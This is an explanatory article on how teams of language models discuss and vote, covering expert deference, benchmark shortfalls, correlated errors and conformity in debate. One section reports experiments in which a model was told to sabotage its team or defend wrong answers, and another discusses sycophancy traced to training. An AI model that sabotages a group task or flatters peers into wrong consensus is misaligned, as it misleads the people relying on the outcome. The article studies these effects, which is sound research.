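Larger human groups did not show the same decline. Meslec and colleagues found no relationship between group size and the shortfall, and Bottger, in *Group composition and performance*, found that larger groups did better on the Moon task. A larger human group is more likely to include someone who is good at the task, whereas the model teams had one expert whatever their size. Bottger also found that groups used their members' ability best when people took part in proportion to their expertise, but in the model teams everyone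 could speak in every round.

Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, report that groups that know who their experts are weigh information more appropriately and generally perform better. But this knowledge isn't always enough. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015), people in Denmark, Iran and China made joint judgements with a partner about what they had seen. They gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, even when they got feedback on how their abilities differed or were paid for joint accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions.

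How much equal weighting hurts a group depends on how unequal its members are. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs of people outperformed their better member when their abilities were similar, but not when one was much weaker. The task matters too. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three to five people solved code-breaking puzzles in fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone. The groups received feedback after each attempt, so a member with a good idea could show that it worked.

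### What the benchmark results show

Pappu and colleagues also report that teams of four different models fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% on five benchmarks. These included Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains very difficult academic questions, and MATH-500, which contains maths problems. Each team answered 100 questions, and the teams' best models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion (%) | Best member alone (%) | Team, expert unnamed (%) | Team, expert named (%) | Any-correct ceiling (%) |
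|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA | 73.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| HLE | 14.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The largest shortfall is on HLE, where a team that was not told who its expert was scored 28.0. That is 41.1% below the ceiling of 47.5, the score if a question counts as correct whenever any member answers it correctly. But the paper defines success as matching the strongest member. By that standard, such teams fell short by only 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks and by 10.5 points on MATH-500, or 0.6% to 14.3% of the best member's score.

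Even the MATH-500 shortfall depended on the procedure. The same models scored 63% in the standard discussion, 70% with the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, and 71% in an open discussion that let members stay silent. All five teams also did better after open discussion than with a simple vote, and the HLE score doubled. Discussion seems to have made it less common for weak members to outvote a strong one, as they could in the earlier example of one strong and two weak voters.

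Teams that knew who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of the ceiling, not the 6.3% to 41.1% that Pappu and colleagues report for them in their conclusion. These teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. With 100 questions per benchmark, each score has a standard error of up to about five points, so no single gain is conclusive.

These gains also don't show that discussion is better than using one model, because the hint gave the team information that the best single model didn't have. The researchers used the correct answers to choose an expert for each question. The named expert was right whenever any member was, so a team that always copied the expert would have reached the ceiling. On SimpleQA, the instructions even described the expert's answer as "known to be correct", and the team came within 2.3 points of the ceiling.

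The ceiling also includes lucky guesses. If four models guess independently and at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). Without a hint, a team cannot tell which guess is right, so some of the gap between its score and the ceiling comes from luck rather than wasted expertise.

"Hold experts back" therefore fits the ranking tasks but is too strong for most of the benchmarks. The team did fail to use expertise on HLE, where it scored 11.5 points below the ceiling even though it knew whose answer to follow. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes the general finding more cautiously, saying that teams "can" hold back their strongest member.

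The type of answer may partly explain the difference. Group members can compromise between fifth and eleventh place by choosing eighth, but there is no midpoint between options B and D. The benchmark teams also included newer and more capable models, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

### Does training for agreeableness cause compromise?

Pappu and colleagues suggest that models compromise partly because developers train them to be agreeable, but acknowledge that they have not tested this. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes earlier research that found sycophancy in several families of models trained this way and traced it partly to people preferring agreeable responses. That research supports the idea that training makes models agreeable,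 but agreeing with a user is different from averaging the views of several models.

Bertalanič and Fortuna say more confidently that conformity in debate comes largely from RLHF. But their experiments distinguish conformity from two other ways peers' messages make reasoning worse, and the proportions of the three vary by model. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) argues that better alignment training alone would not fix sycophancy between models.

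Agreeableness also doesn't explain why models would compromise rather than defer. An agreeable model could defer to the named expert, especially when its instructions tell it to. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that who supposedly holds a belief strongly affects how models respond, and that human experts influence them more than other language models do. A language model teammate described as the most accurate may therefore have less influence than a human expert would.

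People average opinions without RLHF, and models may have learned the habit from human writing. A better test would be to give a model the same ranking tasks before and after RLHF, a comparison Pappu and colleagues also recommend.

### Why one saboteur did little harm

The tendency to compromise may also protect a team from a member who tries to sabotage it. On the two survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. The team's error barely rose, although each condition had only three runs. But in the experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, an influential peer told to defend wrong answers wiped out the gain that an honest one brought, and could leave the group doing worse than a group whose members were all the same model.

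Averaging can cancel out a saboteur's ranking. Suppose three honest members rank all 15 items correctly and the saboteur reverses the order. An item that belongs in third place gets an average position of (3 + 3 + 3 + 13) / 4 = 5.5, and one that belongs in fifth place gets 6.5. Sorting the items by their averages still gives the correct order. Pappu and colleagues did not analyse the saboteur discussions for averaging, so members may instead have rejected a ranking that made no sense.

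The two experiments also differed greatly in how much advantage the bad member had. The saboteur was no more capable than its teammates, who knew enough to rank the items reasonably well, and it had to defend an obviously poor list. Nilayam and colleagues found that a peer defending errors did its early harm when it was more accurate than the receivers on the same task. Weaker receivers may be unable to check the peer's argument, so the group may have no well-informed majority to outweigh it.

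The saboteur experiment also never presented the saboteur as the expert. If it had, a team that followed the strict instruction to copy its expert's ranking would have lost the protection of averaging.

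## Do different models make the same mistakes before they talk?

Different models often make the same mistakes before they talk. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict, even if different companies built them. More accurate models tend to have more similar mistakes. It is still unclear how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much from hard or faulty questions, but shared mistakes limit a group of models whatever the cause.

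### How many independent opinions does a group have?

Adding a model to a group helps most when it correctly answers questions the others get wrong. Suppose three models each answer 70% of questions correctly. A majority vote is right 78.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always fail on the same questions. Debate can't help much in the second case either, because no model has a right answer that the others lack.

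Researchers often describe this overlap as a correlation between errors. It is 0 if one model's failure on a question doesn't help predict whether the other failed, and 1 if they always fail together. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, both would be wrong on 9% of all questions at a correlation of 0, 19.5% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.

A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between pairs into an effective number of independent voters, where n is the number of models:

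n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three models, the formula gives the equivalent of 3 / 1 = 3 independent voters at a correlation of 0, 3 / 2 = 1.5 at 0.5, and 3 / 3 = 1 at 1. Averaging m independent estimates divides their variance by m, and averaging n correlated ones divides it by the smaller number the formula gives. Because the formula describes averages, it is only a rough guide to votes, and it ignores which models are more accurate.

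Adding models soon stops helping. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains, the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand models would count as fewer than two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 pairs before any discussion. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of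 pairs that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

### Shared wrong answers across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

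When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for models choosing at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Almost every pair exceeded the chance rate. Some pairs nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

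Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face, but the researchers lacked this information for many Helm models. Accuracy also affected agreement, especially when both models were strong. The table shows the agreement rates implied by their estimates for two models from different companies, with "strong" and "weak" meaning one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy on that leaderboard.

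| Pair | Same wrong answer, Helm (%) | Same wrong answer, Hugging Face (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 74 | 45 |
| One strong, one weak | 58 | 38 |
| Two weak models | 52 | 39 |
| Random wrong answers | 33 | 13 |

These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. Two strong models have fewer of those, so the rates don't show that strong models share more wrong answers in total. On questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, a typical pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time on each leaderboard. The models disagreed on the rest, so they would have had something to debate.

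Choosing models from different companies helps, but not reliably. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within families (about 0.44) than across them (0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check labels for online products, found a larger difference (0.53 within families and 0.34 across them). Even so, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

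### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a score they call CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA's expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. On four-option questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%, of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their CAPA score is 0.46. Two models that are each right half the time have an expected agreement of only 33.3%, so the same 90% agreement gives them a score of 0.85. CAPA also uses the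 probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MMLU-Pro, where the rise appeared in all 14 subjects. The rise was steeper among models trained further to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training.

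They also suggest that using a different architecture may not make models' errors much more diverse. Their evidence is a version of Falcon built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. But among instruction-trained models, Falcon Mamba had a similarity of about 0.06 with Llama and Mistral models, compared with about 0.17 for the transformer version of Falcon. This looks like a real difference, though one Mamba model is not enough to show that architecture caused it.

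### Hard questions, tempting answers and faulty answer keys

Capable models could make the same mistakes without being alike in any deeper way. Once a model gets most of a test right, its remaining errors will mostly be on hard questions, questions with a tempting wrong option, and questions whose answer key is wrong.

Differences in question difficulty alone can make models' errors highly correlated. Suppose every model has a 95% chance of getting each of 80 easy questions right and a 20% chance on each of 20 hard ones. Any two models would each score 80% on average, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.56 even if they had nothing else in common. A majority vote among three such models would be right 81.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent.

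Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. But their measure doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others, and they acknowledge that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the right one. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the trend. If 3 questions in 100 have the wrong key, they could account for 3 of the 40 apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 3 of the 10 apparent errors of a model that scores 90%. Two strong models that both gave the correct answer would then seem to share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a possible case in which all four models tested answered D to a science question whose official answer was B.

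Weak models may make the same mistakes for a different reason. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that, apart from overall skill, the main pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. Most of this pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain why similarity between models rises with accuracy. They grouped questions by how many models got them right and found that average similarity was much the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but they did not test whether similarity still rises with accuracy among equally hard questions. Their check also can't rule out tempting wrong options or incorrect answer keys as explanations.

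Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the objection more directly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) They reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty, to account for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions. The unexplained correlation between language models shrank sharply, and for some pairs became slightly negative.

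But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a misconception, the question looks hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell whether the models on Helm are independent or so alike that the method misses the similarity.

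Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty as disagreement among 100 people. After Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.391 before shuffling. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap, although some items may be easy for people and hard for language models.

The reason models make the same mistake matters mainly for deciding how to fix it. If they share a misconception, adding a model with different training might help, but if the question is too hard for all of them, the group needs a more capable model.

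### Correlated forecasts

Models also make similar errors when they predict events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet had a correlation of 0.82, and the average over the three pairs of models was 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

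This 0.77 is not comparable with the 60% on Helm, which is how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Forecast errors also reflect how unpredictable the event itself is. If three forecasters gave every event a probability of about 50%, they would all be off by about half in the same direction each time, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even though they shared no false belief.

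By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)), but some of the lost independence comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could avoid. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

### Predicting which models will fail together

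A model's writing might be a better guide to its mistakes than the name of the company that made it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model. They measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately, since texts that share patterns compress better as a pair. They then used scrambled copies of the responses to remove the part of the result that came only from which characters the models used.

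Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers across ten benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure averaged −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten, but clearly different from zero on only four. The shared-failure score averaged 0.167 among pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the most different.

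For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is to models in general, so tempting options are less likely to explain the result. But their baseline assumes that the two models fail independently of each other, so questions that are hard for both can raise the score.

A correlation this weak would not reliably pick out good partners. The result also depends on the correction for characters. Without it, pairs whose writing differed more shared slightly more wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether groups chosen this way perform better.

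### Strong partners or different ones?

Pairing a strong model with a partner may mean choosing between an equally accurate model that tends to make the same mistakes and a weaker one that makes different mistakes. Suppose the strong model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The table compares two possible partners. One is equally accurate, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the strong model's. The other is right 60% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the strong model's.

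| Peer | Only the peer is right | Only the strong model is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong, correlation 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Weaker, correlation 0 | 6 | 36 | 4 |

Compared with the equally strong peer, the weaker peer could correct slightly more of the strong model's mistakes, but it would also dispute eight times as many of the strong model's right answers. To gain from the exchange, the strong model would have to accept good corrections more than six times as readily as bad ones. With the equally strong peer, any ratio above 1 would be enough. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B's ratio was only about 2.6 with the weaker Qwen-7B.

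Voting also tends to favour strong partners. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time, give identical answers on half of all questions, and err independently on the rest. Their majority vote is right 93.6% of the time. If one of these models instead voted with two weaker partners, and all three erred independently, each partner would have to be right about 82% of the time to match that.

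Kim and colleagues found something similar in a simulated job market where models ranked applicants for firms. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models' rankings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

Picking the best model from each family doesn't restore independence. When Kohli did this, the effective number of voters fell from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because there were seven models instead of nine. But the average correlation also rose, to about 0.44.

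A large group of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Weak models probably account for some of that difference. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, although lucky guesses among 15 models would raise that figure.

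Anyone who has a set of questions with known answers can directly measure how much particular models' mistakes overlap. The models should answer alone, because discussion can make their answers more alike.

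## How does discussion lead different models to the same wrong answer?

Discussion tends to spread whichever answer already has the most support. If two models in a group of three share a mistake, the third may drop its correct answer, and every model then reads only answers that agree with its own. This pattern is clear in experiments with copies of one model, where debate made wrong answers more unanimous but barely changed accuracy. The explanation is still partly inferred for groups of different models, whose disagreements seem to last longer.

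### Why agreement can grow while accuracy stays the same

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues represent a debater's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A debater with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one count for every answer the group has just given, including its own.

Take three identical debaters that start with these counts. If two of them answer correctly, the counts become 5 and 3, and each debater's chance of being right rises to 62.5%. If only one does, the counts become 4 and 4, and the chance falls to 50%. On average, the three answers add 1.8 right counts and 1.2 wrong ones, so the expected chance of being right after the round is

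(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 60%

The same holds for every later round, which is the martingale result mentioned earlier.

Agreement still grows because all three debaters read the same answers, so their beliefs move together. Here, the chance that two debaters give the same answer rises from 52% to about 54% after one round.

The effect is easier to see with a more extreme rule. In every round, each debater copies the last answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself. Expected accuracy again stays at 60%, but all three debaters eventually give the same answer, and no answer can change after that. The table assumes two possible answers and independent first answers.

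| | Before discussion (%) | After copying until all agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average member right | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Majority right | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| All three right | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| All three wrong | 6.4 | 40.0 |

The majority vote becomes less accurate, even though the average member doesn't, because copying removes the differences between members' mistakes that helped the first vote. If all three adopted the first majority's answer instead, the group would keep its 64.8% accuracy and be unanimously wrong the other 35.2% of the time.

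In the experiments, votes did become less accurate with more debate. Over seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with a simple vote, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%.

Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual debaters and describe it as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy fit that description on four of the seven tasks but fell by 4 to 9 points between the first and fifth rounds on the other three. The first round also seems to come after the models had read one another's answers. A single copy of Qwen scored 81.4% on arithmetic alone, while the average debater in that round scored 54.0%. Unreadable answers may explain some of this drop, but constant accuracy is at best an approximation for real models.

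### What changes when members differ in ability

The result holds only if each debater's belief equals the average belief of the models whose responses it reads, itself included. This is true of identical copies that all read one another's responses, but not of a strong model with two weak peers.

Suppose the strong model starts with 8 right counts and 2 wrong ones, and each of the two weak models starts with 5 of each. Their initial accuracies are 80%, 50% and 50%, so a round adds 3 counts to each model, of which an average of 1.8 are right. The strong model's expected accuracy falls to (8 + 1.8) / 13, or 75.4%, and each weak model's rises to (5 + 1.8) / 13, or 52.3%. The group's average stays at 60%.

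Choi and colleagues show that this average stays constant if every member reads all the others and all hold their beliefs equally firmly, meaning that their counts have the same total. If the strong model started with counts of 80 and 20 instead, it would fall only to 79.4%, and the group's average would rise to 61.3%. If it started with counts of 0.8 and 0.2, it would fall to 65.0%, and the average would fall to 56.5%. As in the earlier two-model example, a mixed group gains only if its stronger members hold their answers more firmly than its weaker ones.

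The theory also leaves out arguments. A full proof and a bare guess each add one count, so the theory should fit recall questions better than problems where a model can check a peer's work. Choi and colleagues tested what they call heterogeneous debaters, but these were all Qwen2.5-7B with different job descriptions, such as mathematician or lawyer, so the test doesn't show what happens when abilities differ.

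*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* offers another theory, which borrows from physics. It predicts that a group shifts suddenly to a shared bias once its members conform strongly enough. The level of conformity needed depends on the models' initial bias and on how random their answers are.

### Why a repeated mistake looks like evidence

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain how a majority can mislead a model that would have been right alone. In their theory, a model infers an underlying idea from the question and bases its answer on it. Each peer response then shifts the inference toward ideas that would have made that response likely.

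For example, suppose the question is which country has the most time zones. The answer is France, because of its overseas territories, but Russia is a tempting mistake. A strong model starts with odds of 4:1 for France over Russia. It also assumes that a peer is three times as likely to answer "Russia" when Russia is correct as when France is. One such answer changes the odds to 4:3, so the model stays with France. A second changes them to 4:9, and the model switches to Russia.

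This calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence. If both peers learned the same misconception from similar text, the second answer adds almost no evidence, and the odds should stay near 4:3. But the strong model can't easily tell from the peers' messages whether they reached the answer independently.

Estornell and Liu prove that as more responses express the same idea, that idea comes to determine the next answer, regardless of the question. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more models in the group share a misconception. In a large group of identical models, the leading idea stops changing, so Estornell and Liu argue for more diverse abilities and responses. The results about repetition and identical models apply as the number of responses or models grows without limit, so they don't show how strong either effect is in a group of three.

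Their own experiments give little evidence that mixing models is a remedy by itself. Groups of six debated for up to ten rounds on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), high-school exam questions from MMLU, arithmetic, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Group | BoolQ (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GPT-3.5 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 88 |
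| 6 Llama-3-8B | 78 | 70 | 55 | 33 |
| 6 Mistral-7B | 82 | 65 | 51 | 19 |
| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Llama-3-8B | 82 | 73 | 56 | 76 |
| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Mistral-7B | 83 | 69 | 52 | 56 |
| 3 Llama-3-8B, 3 Mistral-7B | 80 | 69 | 49 | 22 |

In all 12 comparisons, the mixed group scored lower than the better of the two same-model groups. This doesn't refute the theory, because replacing half of a group with weaker models makes it less capable as well as more diverse. Diversity may have helped on arithmetic, where GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 together scored 76%, well above the 60.5% midpoint between their same-model groups. But all three mixed groups fell below the midpoint on TruthfulQA, where diversity should matter most because shared misconceptions are common. Those shortfalls were only 3 to 5 points, and each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points.

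The experiments by Ferreira and colleagues support the prediction better, since mixed teams overturned more of their wrong initial majorities than same-model teams did. A wrong majority therefore seems less likely to last in a mixed group, even if the group doesn't end up more accurate than its best member.

### What happens among copies of one model

Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with three rounds of solitary reflection, using three copies of the same model each time. They left out questions where their software couldn't read every answer, because unreadable first answers would have made the initial vote look worse. Including those questions would have raised the apparent gain from debate to about three points.

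| Model | Right, first vote (%) | Right, after debate (%) | Wrong unanimity, reflection (%) | Wrong unanimity, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0 | 89.2 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 77.8 | 11.8 | 19.2 |

For the third model, Gemma-4-E4B, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points over the first vote. Wrong unanimity was 3.6 points higher with debate than with reflection, and this difference ranged from 3.1 to 7.4 points across the three models. Llama's gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

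These figures imply that unanimity was a poor guide to whether a debating group was right. After debate, Qwen's groups were wrong on 10.8% of the questions, and in about nine in ten of those cases all three copies gave the same wrong answer.

Debate mostly strengthened the existing majority. When the initial majority was wrong, both Qwen and Llama groups unanimously settled on its answer 76% of the time. With reflection, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. In debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the original majority's answer won 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group ended right or wrong, so debate seems to amplify majorities regardless of whether they are correct.

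Longer debates removed nearly all the remaining disagreement. After 12 rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% after reflection. The debaters' errors were then so correlated that three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three reflecting copies were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

The group's answer can still be better than one model's opinion. If three models vote and then all accept the result, that result draws on three opinions, but the models count as a single voter from then on. This loss of independence matters when a later step relies on the models being able to disagree, such as when they vote again or when a person treats their unanimity as a sign of certainty.

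*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a ballot meant to verify the group's answer corrected errors when it was held before the debate, but not when it was held afterwards. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the lost disagreement came from models reconsidering their answers and seeing which ones their peers had chosen, and full debate added only a little more.

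Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with reflection in groups of ten copies of the same model. On difficult exam questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen2.5-7B copies agreed after debate, compared with 81.7% after reflection, but the groups were less accurate after debate (60.7%, compared with 66.7%). Llama-3.1-8B copies also agreed more after debate (79.6%, compared with 64.0%), with no significant difference in accuracy.

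On the arithmetic word problems, Qwen copies followed the group only slightly less often when they read fewer peers' responses. They adopted the group's most common answer 69.4% of the time when each read two peers and 73.4% when each read nine.

Debate can also lower accuracy without producing consensus. On the arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% after reflection but only 20.7% after debate, and agreement fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Its copies abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the extra text disrupted the model's reasoning, which is a different failure from following a majority.

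They also found that groups often failed to choose a right answer that one of their members had given. After debate, at least one of ten Llama copies was right on 69.3% of the exam questions, but the vote was right on only 45.0%. They attribute this gap mainly to conformity. But lucky guesses also inflate the 69.3% figure, so the gap doesn't measure how many well-founded answers the discussion suppressed.

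### How a mistake could take over a mixed group

In this invented example, one strong model debates the earlier question about time zones with two weaker models from different companies.

1. **First answers.** Both weaker models answer Russia, because they share the same misconception. The strong model answers France.
2. **First exchange.** Each weaker model reads one peer that agrees with it and one that doesn't, and keeps its answer. The strong model reads two arguments about how wide Russia is, treats them as independent evidence and switches to Russia.
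3. **Second exchange.** Each model now reads only the latest responses. All three support Russia, and none mentions France's overseas territories.
4. **Final vote.** The group answers Russia by three votes to none.

The first vote would also have been wrong, by two to one, so the debate didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. But it removed the only sign that the answer was doubtful, along with the argument that could have corrected it. The debate could have led the group to the right answer if the strong model had listed the territories and the others had recognised them.

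Experiments with different models support the first two steps. Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer before discussion, and Wynn and colleagues found that models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. The later steps are inferred from experiments with copies of one model. Neither Batra and colleagues nor Bertalanič and Fortuna tested mixed groups, so the increases in agreement they found may not occur when the models differ.

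Disagreement lasted much longer in the mixed group that He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied in *Minority Sentinel*. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, they were still split two to one on 39.1% of them. This may be partly because each model was given a different character and GPT-4o-mini was told to resist conformity.

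When the models were split at the end of the debate, the lone model was right 25.5% of the time. This figure doesn't show how many models had switched from a right answer to a wrong one during the debate.

Unanimous answers were no more reliable than split votes on at least one benchmark, WinoGrande. Each question has two possible answers, so the majority is right whenever the lone model is wrong, which happened on 129 of the 150 split questions (86%). The vote was right on about 281 of all 332 questions, so the unanimous answer was right on about 152 of the remaining 182 (84%). The models therefore agreed on a wrong answer about 30 times, but we can't tell from the experiment how often they would have done so without discussion.

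### Can a group keep its disagreements?

Some remedies start the debate with more disagreement. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate more first answers than they need and keep a set with as many different answers as possible. If nine of ten answers share a mistake and the tenth is right, this method ensures the right one enters the debate.

But selecting for variety discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of ten answers are right and the other four are all wrong in different ways. A vote would easily choose the right answer, but the five most varied answers would include it only once, and the models would have to pick it out by debating. The proof by Zhu and colleagues that variety helps assumes that starting with more distinct answers never makes a debate less likely to succeed.

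They also have debaters state their confidence from 0 to 10, and use reinforcement learning to make these scores accurate and to teach models to use them. This can break the martingale. If 60% of answers are right, and right answers get an average confidence of 8 while wrong ones get 5, then right answers receive

(0.6 × 8) / (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5) = 71%

of the total weight. If models are equally confident in both, the share stays at 60%, and if they are more confident in their mistakes, it falls. Shared misconceptions are therefore the hardest case, because models may hold them with great confidence.

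Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both standard debate and a majority vote across six reasoning benchmarks. The debaters were copies of one model. The training also rewarded right answers, so some of the gain may come from each model answering better on its own.

Estornell and Liu try to preserve variety during the debate by keeping the most varied and relevant responses between rounds. They also have a model rewrite responses to correct misconceptions. Their method improved 11 of their 12 mixed-group results by 1 to 12 points over standard debate and left the other unchanged. The rewriting uses extra computation, which may account for part of the gain. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) proposes a related method that learns which peers each model should read, to make it harder for a majority to dominate.

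He and colleagues let the debate run unchanged and then decide whether to overturn the majority. Their classifier, a set of decision trees called Minority Sentinel, uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone model kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. Overturning the majority helps only if the lone model is more likely to be right, and it usually isn't. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the 686 split votes, starting from an overall accuracy of 74.3%.

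| Rule | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes overturned | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the lone model's answer | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 24 | 12 | +0.7 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
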